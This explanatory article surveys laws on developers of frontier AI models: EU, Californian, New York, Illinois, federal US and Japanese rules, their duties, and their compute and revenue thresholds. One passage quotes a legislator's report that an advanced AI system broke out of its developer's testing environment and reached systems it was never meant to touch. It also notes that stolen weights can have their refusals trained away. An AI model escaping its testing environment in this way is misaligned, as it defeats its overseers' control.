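# Designated developers of AI foundation models and their duties: safety verification, sharing of risk assessments, and reporting

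## Why the law singles out developers of foundation models

A designated developer of AI foundation models is a company that has special legal duties concerning severe risks because it builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. It typically has to assess whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control, publish its rules for handling these risks, and report its assessments and serious incidents to a government agency. In some schemes, an official body names the companies. More often, a law sets criteria, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, and every company that meets them automatically has these duties.

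These laws are new and cover few companies. The European Union's rules for model developers began to apply in August 2025, and California's in January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the California law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

### Models, weights and the companies around them

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains and other people can then adapt to many different tasks. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets three conditions: the company must have used broad training data, it must have built the model to produce general rather than specialised output, and the model must be suitable for many different tasks. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* sets the same conditions. A model that drafts contracts, writes code and answers medical questions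 meets them, but a program that only finds tumours on X-ray images does not, however good it is. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing.

A foundation model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a language model predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a great many repetitions, the weights encode many facts and skills. The developer usually trains the model further so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests.

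Developers don't program a model's abilities one by one, so even they have to run tests to find out what it can do. The model's weights are data in a file, so a thief who copies the file has the model, can run it on other machines, and can often remove its refusals with a little extra training. This is why the laws emphasize the security of weights so heavily.

The developer is the company that trains the model. A deployer uses the model in its own organisation or in a product for others, and a user is the person who types the question or receives the answer. If a bank rents access to a model and builds a customer-service assistant on it, the bank is the deployer and its customer is the user. One company can fill several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and also runs ChatGPT on them. The New York statute defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained a sufficiently large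 model or begun to train one, so the bank is not a frontier developer.

New York and EU law use "deploy" differently. In the New York text, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party. EU law calls the developer a "provider" and reserves "deployer" for whoever uses a finished AI system under its own authority. It calls a company that builds its own system on someone else's model a "downstream provider".

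### The case for duties on the developer

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that general-purpose models are the foundation for many different AI systems. A flaw in a model can therefore appear in thousands of products at once, and a repair by the developer can reach all of them. Testing by the developer also saves effort, because a serious test of whether a model helps with weapons needs specialists and careful handling of dangerous material, and it would make little sense for every bank and school to repeat it.

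The law also singles out developers because they have information that deployers lack. A deployer that rents a model sends text in and gets text back. It cannot inspect the training data or check who inside the developer's company can copy the weights. It also does not normally see how the model behaved before the developer trained it to refuse harmful requests, which indicates what a thief could get out of stolen weights. A government that wants this information has to ask the developer.

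Some dangers also arise before a model has a deployer. Developers use their newest models internally, often for months, to write code and do research. Representative Erin Houchin gave an example when she helped introduce a federal bill in July 2026. She said that an advanced AI system had that week broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never supposed to touch (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A law about customer-facing products would miss such an event because it began during the developer's internal testing.

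Supporters also make an argument about cost. Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor, said in the same statement that the bill would bind only the handful of companies with the most powerful models and leave start-ups alone. This supports limiting the class to large developers, but it does not show that those developers, rather than the businesses that use their models, should carry the duties.

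### The objection from use

Opponents argue that harm depends on what people do with a model. The same model can sort invoices or screen loan applicants, and the danger is very different in each case. The deployer knows who the users are, what harm a wrong answer would do and whether a person checks the result, while the developer of a general tool cannot foresee every use.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California made a version of this argument in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill on large models. In his veto message, he objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it imposed stringent standards on even the most basic functions performed by a large model.

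Developers who publish their weights for anyone to download cannot supervise or recall the copies. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. A developer responsible for every later use of its weights would have a strong reason never to release them.

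Which party should bear the duty depends on the kind of harm. If a bank's assistant treats loan applicants unfairly, the bank is well placed to notice and correct it, so a duty on the bank makes sense. But someone who wants to make a nerve agent will not carry out a risk assessment because a statute requires one. In that case, the developer is often the last party in the chain that is likely to obey the law and can also change the model. If the developer publishes the model's weights, its influence ends at release, so the tests before release matter more.

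US legislators have accordingly confined the special duties to what they call catastrophic risk. In the New York act this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
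- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The objection has influenced the legislative wording. The New York definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, as well as harm to which the model, together with other software, did not materially contribute. A large developer may still argue that another person or factor caused the damage. The federal bill would leave states free to regulate deployers and users, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The EU covers both model developers and high-risk uses in one statute.

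So the law can regulate both developers and uses. The argument from information is strong when the duty is to test a model, secure its weights and disclose the test results, since nobody else can do these things as well. It is much weaker as a reason to hold the developer liable for whatever a user does, because the deployer's decisions matter as much there as the model does. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two pending bills on that separate question, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue both the operators and the developers of AI agents over hacking incidents.

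A developer can measure whether its model answers questions about pathogens, but neither side has solved the much harder problem of predicting what the model will do once a deployer connects it to new tools, private data and other models. Tests before release are necessary for this kind of regulation to work, but they may miss dangers that appear only in use.

### From promises to statutes

The present duties began as voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which the White House announced on 21 July 2023. The companies agreed, among other things, to test models internally and through outside experts before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased weights, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Several commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on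 the market. The companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments, and no agency was responsible for checking compliance.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made a small part of this compulsory by requiring developers of the very largest models to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directs agencies to eliminate regulatory barriers to AI development, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. But Brookings points out that the California legislature adopted the same threshold for large models that Biden's order had used.

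The EU's AI Act, a binding law, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. In December 2024, South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which combines support for the industry with safety duties. In Japan, a draft from early 2024 would have had the government designate developers, but the AI Promotion Act that the Diet passed in May 2025 creates no class of designated developers and relies on cooperation instead.

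In the United States, the states acted first. After Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, a working group he had called for recommended whistleblower protection and alignment with leading safety practice. The legislature then passed a much narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it the first state law to require standardised safety and transparency disclosures from developers of frontier models, the US term for foundation models above a very high threshold of training computation. Brookings judges that much of the law requires what the big companies already claimed to be doing. That makes it easy for them to accept, and Anthropic endorsed the final bill. The legal change is still considerable, because a company that drops one of these practices can now face a penalty.

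New York's legislators acted for a similar reason. Their act includes a finding that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all were providing consistent and sufficient information. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had agreed amendments with the legislature, and these became law on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as aligning the act with California's.

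Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The whistleblower and state disclosure duties take effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties of large developers on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The same firm argues that the three state laws now amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models across the country.

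The Trump administration has tried to stop this spread of state law. In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, it directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). An executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, would ordinarily need an act of Congress.

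On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft, called the Great American AI Act, also covered topics such as workforce development and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its sponsors then put the rules for frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees.

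The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring, but its text is no longer settled. After Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline of a new version on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the new version would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, and that Trahan had not released the full text. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

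Other proposals compete with it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a bill that would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, a requirement similar to the one California dropped.

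The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Regime | What it is | Adopted or introduced | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU regulation on AI systems and general-purpose models | 2024 | In force since 1 August 2024; model developers' duties apply since 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | State statute on frontier model transparency | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
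| New York RAISE Act | State statute on frontier model transparency and reporting | Signed December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State statute on frontier model safety, with audits | Signed 6 July 2026 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | National statute on AI promotion and safety | Passed December 2024 | In force since 22 January 2026 |
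| Japan's AI Promotion Act | National statute on AI research and use; no designated developers | Passed May 2025 | Fully in force since 1 September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | US federal bill on frontier developers | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Not law; in committee, with a rewrite under way |

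## The Japanese draft of 2024: designation, seven duties and regular reports

Four lawyers and a professor at Hitotsubashi University wrote the Japanese draft on designated developers. In February 2024 they presented it to the governing Liberal Democratic Party's project team on AI, led by Masaaki Taira, a member of the House of Representatives. 殿村, 岡田 and colleagues (2024), in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, "Draft on legal governance for promoting responsible AI"), gave the planned statute the provisional name Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI. The draft was a private proposal, according to *Publishing of a working draft* (2024), an English summary by the law firm Atsumi & Sakai. The outline fills only a few slides, but it covers designation, duties, reports and penalties, so it is a useful short example of how the longer laws elsewhere are built.

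The argument for a statute used two scenarios, both about foreign companies. In one, a company offers a service in Japan that runs on its own frontier model, and its home country takes no part in the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary framework for advanced AI. The Japanese government knows nothing about the model's specifications, training data or security, so it cannot assess the risk. In the other, a large American developer voluntarily gives Japan some information in normal times. When something goes wrong, the developer responds first to the American and European authorities that have legal powers over it. Japanese officials get less information and get it later, and the damage may spread in the meantime.

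A developer in trouble has an obvious reason to respond first to the regulator that can fine it. But a Japanese statute would get Japan an earlier response only if Japan could enforce the penalties against a company with few staff or assets in the country.

### Designation and its open questions

Under the draft, the government would designate companies that develop foundation models of a certain scale and purpose. According to Atsumi & Sakai, the draft was not meant to cover small models or start-ups. It does not fix the boundary, but its examples of possible criteria are the number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights in the model), the training data, and whether the model serves general purposes. A parameter count is easy to state in a law but becomes outdated as developers get more ability out of smaller models. Training compute, which EU and US lawmakers chose, is not among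 the examples.

The draft also left open whether the government should designate developers on its own initiative or have them notify it first. The EU AI Act combines both methods. Notification takes the state little work, since each company compares itself with the criteria and comes forward if it meets them. But a company can keep quiet, so the draft left open whether to punish those that fail to notify. If officials designate developers themselves, they need facts about a model before its developer has any duty to disclose them, so the draft also left open whether to give officials a power of investigation.

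The drafters considered limiting the law to models used in services offered in Japan. It would then cover an American company whose chatbot Japanese customers use, but not a company that runs its model only inside its own offices abroad. It could also cover a foreign developer that has never done business in Japan, if a Japanese firm downloads the developer's published weights and builds a product on them. The slides do not address that case.

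The draft listed open points for further work, including whether it was necessary and acceptable to regulate the developers of foundation models at all.

### The seven duties

A designated developer would have to set up internal arrangements to:

- verify the safety of AI in especially high-risk areas, both itself and through outsiders, for example by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous;
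- share information about risks with other companies and the government;
- invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights;
- encourage third parties to find and report vulnerabilities;
- adopt a way of telling users that generative AI is in use;
- publish what its AI can and cannot do;
- promote research on the risks that AI poses to society.

The draft compares this list with the White House commitments of 2023 to show how closely the two agree. The list omits only the American companies' promise to develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. Borrowing the other commitments made it harder for those companies to call the duties impractical, since they had already promised to fulfil them.

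Wording that suits a promise can be too loose for a statute. A company could meet a duty to invest in cybersecurity by hiring one more security engineer, or a duty to promote research by funding a single workshop. The American text is more specific in places. For example, it mentions dangerous or emergent capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards under information sharing, and insider threats under security.

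The list also does not require developers to hold back a model that does badly in its tests. A developer could find that its model gives real help with a biological weapon, share that finding with the government, and release the model anyway, unless an industry standard or a government order prevented it. Atsumi & Sakai note that the draft, unlike the European rules, did not envisage immediate bans or restrictions on particular models because of their content.

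### Co-regulation

The duties are loose partly by design. The law would state them in abstract terms, and each developer or an industry association would then publish detailed standards or codes of conduct. Atsumi & Sakai call this co-regulation, in which the government decides what companies must do and the private sector decides how. For example, the law would require red-teaming, and an industry code would set the size and frequency of the tests. The precedents cited for this approach were the EU's use of private standards bodies to fill in the requirements of its AI Act and Japan's own law on transparency in digital platform trading.

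The main argument for this arrangement is speed. Testing methods for AI models change within months, and an industry body can revise a code faster than a parliament can amend a statute. Developers also know more than officials about how their models fail and which tests reveal those failures. A code can also allow for differences between companies, such as whether they publish their model weights.

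The same arrangement lets the regulated companies decide how strict the rules are. Very few companies train models of this size, so their industry association would consist largely of the companies its code is meant to restrain. Each would gain from tests that are cheap and easy to pass. The arrangement also makes the law harder to enforce. If the statute only requires developers to verify safety, and the industry code allows a two-day test, a regulator will struggle to show that a company which ran one broke the law. If the industry writes no code, the company can argue that nobody told it what the duty required.

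The drafters saw at least part of the problem, since their open points include several possible checks. The government could leave the standards to a private standards organisation, as in the EU. It could also require that people outside the industry help draft the codes. The draft cites the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission invites interested parties to help write codes of conduct. Another option was certification by private bodies, which could then suspend or withdraw a certificate. The draft left these choices open, although whether co-regulation in Japan would have amounted to more than self-regulation depended largely on them.

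### Reports, review and penalties

Designated developers would report regularly on how they were meeting the seven duties, either to the government or to a third-party body such as Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government had just founded. The government would review the reports and could ask industry and other interested parties for their views. It would publish its assessment and could require a developer to correct shortcomings. If a developer broke its duties or an incident occurred, officials could demand further information and inspect its premises. The draft left open whether developers would also have to make their reports public.

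The government can therefore catch a weak code when it reviews the reports or when it orders corrections. Both tasks require officials who can tell a serious test from a superficial one. The AI Safety Institute was still small well after the draft appeared. The Cabinet Office paper *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, on the government's response to party proposals, quotes a party request to raise the institute's staff from 30 to 60. Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200, to match the British institute.

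According to the slide on supervision, companies would face administrative surcharges or criminal penalties for breaking the duty to report or disobeying an order. On that reading, poor security would not itself be punishable. The government would first have to discover the problem and order a correction, and could punish the developer only if it ignored the order. The draft's one-page summary is broader, with penalties for breaches of duties and orders generally. The draft does not propose amounts or specify which breaches should be crimes.

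### What Japan enacted instead

The government took up the question in July 2024 through an expert study group, and the draft's five writers were well placed to influence it. The minutes of the group's 12 September meeting (AI制度研究会, 2024) list two of them as members and a third as a member of the AI Strategy Council, the government's expert council on AI. An undated discussion paper from 内閣府, the Cabinet Office, has a separate heading for developers of high-impact, high-risk AI, so the government was aware of the idea of special rules for powerful developers.

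*中間とりまとめ*, the interim report of the council and the study group (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会), nevertheless took a softer course. It followed seven meetings, hearings with 15 researchers, businesses and others, and a public consultation. For safety, it recommended that the state issue guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, that businesses cooperate with them, and that the state investigate and give advice. Further rules for future risks would remain under study.

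The prime minister's office's summary of the resulting act, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*, gives as reasons for the law that Japan lags in developing and using AI and that many citizens are anxious about it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* similarly notes that Japan ranked only twelfth in the world for private AI investment. On this view, a law with inspections and fines might have discouraged the investment Japan wanted.

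The AI Promotion Act has 28 articles, and most of them concern what the government itself must do. The English text in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) contains three that matter most to a developer:

- Article 7 covers anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, or uses AI in business. They are to endeavour to make active use of the technology, and they must cooperate with the measures of national and local government.
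- Article 13 tells the government to issue guidelines in keeping with international norms.
- Article 16 tells the government to collect information on AI, to analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use or development has infringed citizens' rights, and to give businesses guidance and advice on the basis of the results.

Readers disagree about how strong Article 7 is. FPF's analysis, which relies on a machine translation, describes it as a non-binding duty to "endeavor to cooperate". In the government's translation, "endeavor" applies to the active use of AI, and businesses "must" cooperate. The prime minister's office also uses the mandatory form in its Japanese summary. The difference is small in practice because the Act contains no penalty for a business that refuses.

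Suppose officials suspect that a chatbot gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent. The 2024 draft would have let them demand information from its designated developer, inspect the premises, order a correction and punish the developer if it disobeyed. The Act instead lets them study the matter, ask the developer to explain itself and advise it to change the model. Article 16 also directs them mainly to cases in which someone has already suffered an infringement, whereas the draft's regular reports would have covered safety tests done before any harm occurred. The criminal code and industry-specific laws still apply, but they were not written to make a developer disclose its test results.

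The government may have one informal sanction. FPF cites Japanese press reports that the government could probably publish the names of companies responsible for significant infringements. The Act has no article on this, so the power would presumably have to rest on the phrase "other necessary measures" in Article 16. Publicity could hurt a company that sells to Japanese banks and ministries. It would matter much less to the developer in the first scenario, which comes from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process and may have little reputation in Japan to protect.

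The guidelines matter more in practice than the Act's few words on business suggest. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a law firm's newsletter on Japanese AI law, warns companies not to assume that they can do nothing because the Act has no penalties. The government adopted its Article 13 guidelines on 19 December 2025, and a revised version of its separate guidelines for AI businesses appeared on 31 March 2026. The firm treats the two documents as the rules of conduct to follow in practice.

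### The party's proposals of 2026

A year after the Act passed, the Liberal Democratic Party's AI and web3 subcommittee prepared a new policy paper, which the party released on 19 May 2026 as part of a wider digital package, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026). In the party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), the subcommittee credits the party with proposing the framework that became the Act, but finds that the government has few effective means of dealing with AI problems that existing law does not cover. It wants legislators to stop waiting for a serious accident before starting work on a law, and to review and update binding rules continually.

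The most concrete demand for reports concerns copyright. Foreign video generators had produced images that resembled well-known Japanese characters. The subcommittee wants the Cabinet Office to ask services that often produce such material to explain their countermeasures and training data, and then to issue guidance or advice under the Act. UPI (2026) reported in April that the party wanted operators to "be required" to explain these things, but the English edition of the paper is milder and refers to active requests. Even if companies had to comply, these reports would deal with infringing output from particular services, while the 2024 draft would have required designated developers to report regularly on safety testing, security and the rest of the seven duties.

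In a separate chapter that comes closer to the concerns of 2024, the subcommittee warns that malfunctioning AI agents could endanger lives, property and national security, and that someone must ensure the safety of the underlying models on which Japanese products will depend. In summary slides from April, the Liberal Democratic Party proposes to strengthen the enforcement of Article 16, update the legal system and give the AI Safety Institute more capacity for technical evaluation and auditing. The slides do not mention fines or other penalties, or a class of designated developers. Article 16 provides only for research, guidance and advice, so stronger enforcement probably could not compel an unwilling company to report unless the Diet also amended the Act.

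The Cabinet has accepted the need for a review but has not committed to new powers. According to One Asia Lawyers, the Cabinet's second basic plan on AI, adopted on 14 July 2026, promises an active and constant review of the system, including the Act. In August the firm still described the Act as having no penalties and, in substance, only one provision addressed to companies, Article 7.

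## Who is covered: thresholds of compute, money and capability

The 2024 Japanese draft left its thresholds open, but lawmakers in the EU and the United States had to set numerical ones. They want to cover models that could cause a catastrophe, but nobody can measure that danger before a model exists, and experts often disagree about it afterwards. The laws therefore rely on criteria that are easier to establish: how much computation the developer used in training, how much money it earns or spends and, in the EU, what the model can do.

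### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. For language models, the usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is the compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The factor of six comes from the training procedure. To predict the next token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It needs about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the weights.

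The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of what it would take if all the parameters were active.

Compute serves as a proxy for capability because larger models trained on more data have generally been able to do more. Caputo (2025) explains that scaling laws, the observed relations between resources and performance, roughly predict what a training run will produce, and that regulators can see which companies are acquiring the resources. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), compute is also practical because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that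 a developer can estimate fairly easily, so the law needs only one threshold. The Commission nevertheless calls it an imperfect proxy.

The lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps decide whether EU law treats a model as general-purpose. Under the guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more compute than that and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data (about 17 trillion tokens, by the formula) takes roughly this much compute. The criterion is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, while a model below the threshold can qualify in exceptional cases if it performs a wide range of tasks well. The Commission's draft had a lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP according to DLA Piper. The Commission raised it after concluding that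 the small models among its examples were academic and non-profit research projects, which the law was not meant to cover.

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to the upper tier, models with systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission but can contest the classification.

California and the FRONTIER Act use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research shows that models above this threshold are especially likely to be catastrophic. Most supporters of SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill that used the same threshold, defended it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

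### What counts towards the total

After the first long training run, developers continue training the model by fine-tuning it on smaller, selected sets of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that scored well. California's law counts the compute for fine-tuning and other later modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The text of the FRONTIER Act on Rep. Lori Trahan's website also names reinforcement learning.

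When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, the standard view was that pretraining, the first stage, used about 99 percent of the compute, so later training was too small to matter. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan report, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent and expected the share to grow. A share that large can change a model's legal class. For example, a pretraining run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP is below the EU's upper threshold of 10^25, but if pretraining is only 80 percent of the total, the total is about 1.1 × 10^25 and the model is above the threshold.

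PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that EU providers must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material that another model writes). The FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that the compute used to generate it does not count.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, raises a similar question because it takes far less compute than building the same abilities from scratch. According to DLA Piper, the EU guidelines require the developer to add the compute that went into the original model. The same applies to a quantised version, which stores each weight with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The FRONTIER Act counts modifications to a "preceding foundation model", but a distilled model often has an entirely new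 set of weights, so it is doubtful that the original's compute would count.

A company that further trains another company's model, for example by fine-tuning one whose weights are public, becomes a provider only if it uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25. Hardly anyone will reach this, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But DLA Piper says it has seen fine-tuning with modest amounts of data and compute quickly change what a model can do. The one-third rule therefore spares thousands of small businesses from regulation but also exempts someone who gives a model a dangerous skill with little compute.

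Other accounting questions have no obvious answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the same stretch of training twice if the run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, or count an experimental technique that brought no improvement. If a model keeps learning from its users after release, it is unclear when training stops. Legislators can settle each question, but states may settle it differently. A developer close to a threshold also has a reason to prefer the method that gives the lowest total.

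### Revenue and spending

American lawmakers use financial thresholds to decide which frontier developers should have heavier duties. Revenue mainly indicates whether a company can afford to comply, while spending on AI is closer to a measure of how seriously it is trying to build the most capable models.

In California, a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above 500 million dollars in the preceding calendar year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators raised this figure from 100 million dollars to address opponents' concerns. A developer that meets only the compute threshold has lighter duties.

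All of a company's revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI, so a supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would count as large. Revenue often comes years after the training that creates the risk, so a start-up that had raised several billion dollars from investors and trained an equally capable model would not count as large if it had sold little.

The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by adding a spending test. It has two tiers, and officials would apply both to the preceding 36 months, with a new calculation on the first day of each month:

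| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | above $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | above $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

The lower tier requires an average of about 17 million dollars in revenue and 333 million in AI spending a year over the three years. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for them. A company must meet both the revenue and the spending threshold to fall within a tier. A laboratory that spent 20 billion dollars of investors' money but earned less than 50 million in revenue over the three years would fall within neither tier.

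According to the Future of Privacy Forum's 2025 description, the first version of New York's act counted only spending on compute and covered developers that spent over 100 million dollars on it. Amendments in March 2026 brought the act closer to California's.

These thresholds will become outdated, and the laws differ on who can change them. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to take account of improvements in algorithms. If those improvements allowed developers to build dangerous models with less compute, a lower threshold might be sensible, but the Under Secretary would have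 to ask Congress for it.

### Capability and the Commission's discretion

Unlike the American laws, the EU Act can classify a model by what it can do. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

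According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, the Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises as the most advanced models improve. A model that equalled the best in 2024 may fall short of the standard two years later, even though it is just as able to help someone make a weapon.

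Lawyers can also dispute whether high-impact capabilities alone put a model in the systemic-risk class. The Act defines systemic risk separately, as a risk with a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must show such a risk as well as high-impact capabilities. On that reading, the provider of a very capable model with few users and no foreseeable large-scale harm could argue that the model falls outside the class.

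Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider when it designates a model. Compute is one item, along with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

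*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model, even though its training took 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the amount that creates the presumption. The argument rests partly on the model's specialised inputs and outputs. The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model. ESM3 does not meet the guidelines' usual test, which requires language, images or video, so the case depends on the exception for models with unusually broad abilities. An important biological model can therefore fall outside rules that legislators wrote with chatbots in mind.

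A capability test measures danger much more directly than compute does, but it is harder to use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls the compute threshold the most concrete of the EU's ways to identify a model with systemic risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a dangerous test result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to run the test. The EU's presumption limits this problem, because a developer above 10^25 FLOP is covered whether or not it tests for dangerous capabilities.

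### Three developers compared

Suppose three companies each train a general-purpose language model that uses all its parameters for every token, and offer it in the EU and the United States.

The first developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The second trains a model with 400 billion parameters on the same amount of data, which takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The third trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. This third developer has earned 200 million dollars, all of it in the last calendar year, and has spent 3 billion dollars on AI over the last 36 months.

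| Developer | Training compute | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose model; no presumption of systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered |
| Second | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumed to have systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered |
| Third | 1.2 × 10^26 | Presumed to have systemic risk | Frontier developer, but not large | Large frontier developer |

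The second company is in the EU's upper tier but outside both American schemes, which cover only companies that have trained or begun to train a frontier model, regardless of wealth. The third is large under the federal bill because its 200 million exceeds the 50 million threshold and its 3 billion exceeds the 1 billion threshold. It is not large in California, where it falls 300 million short of the threshold.

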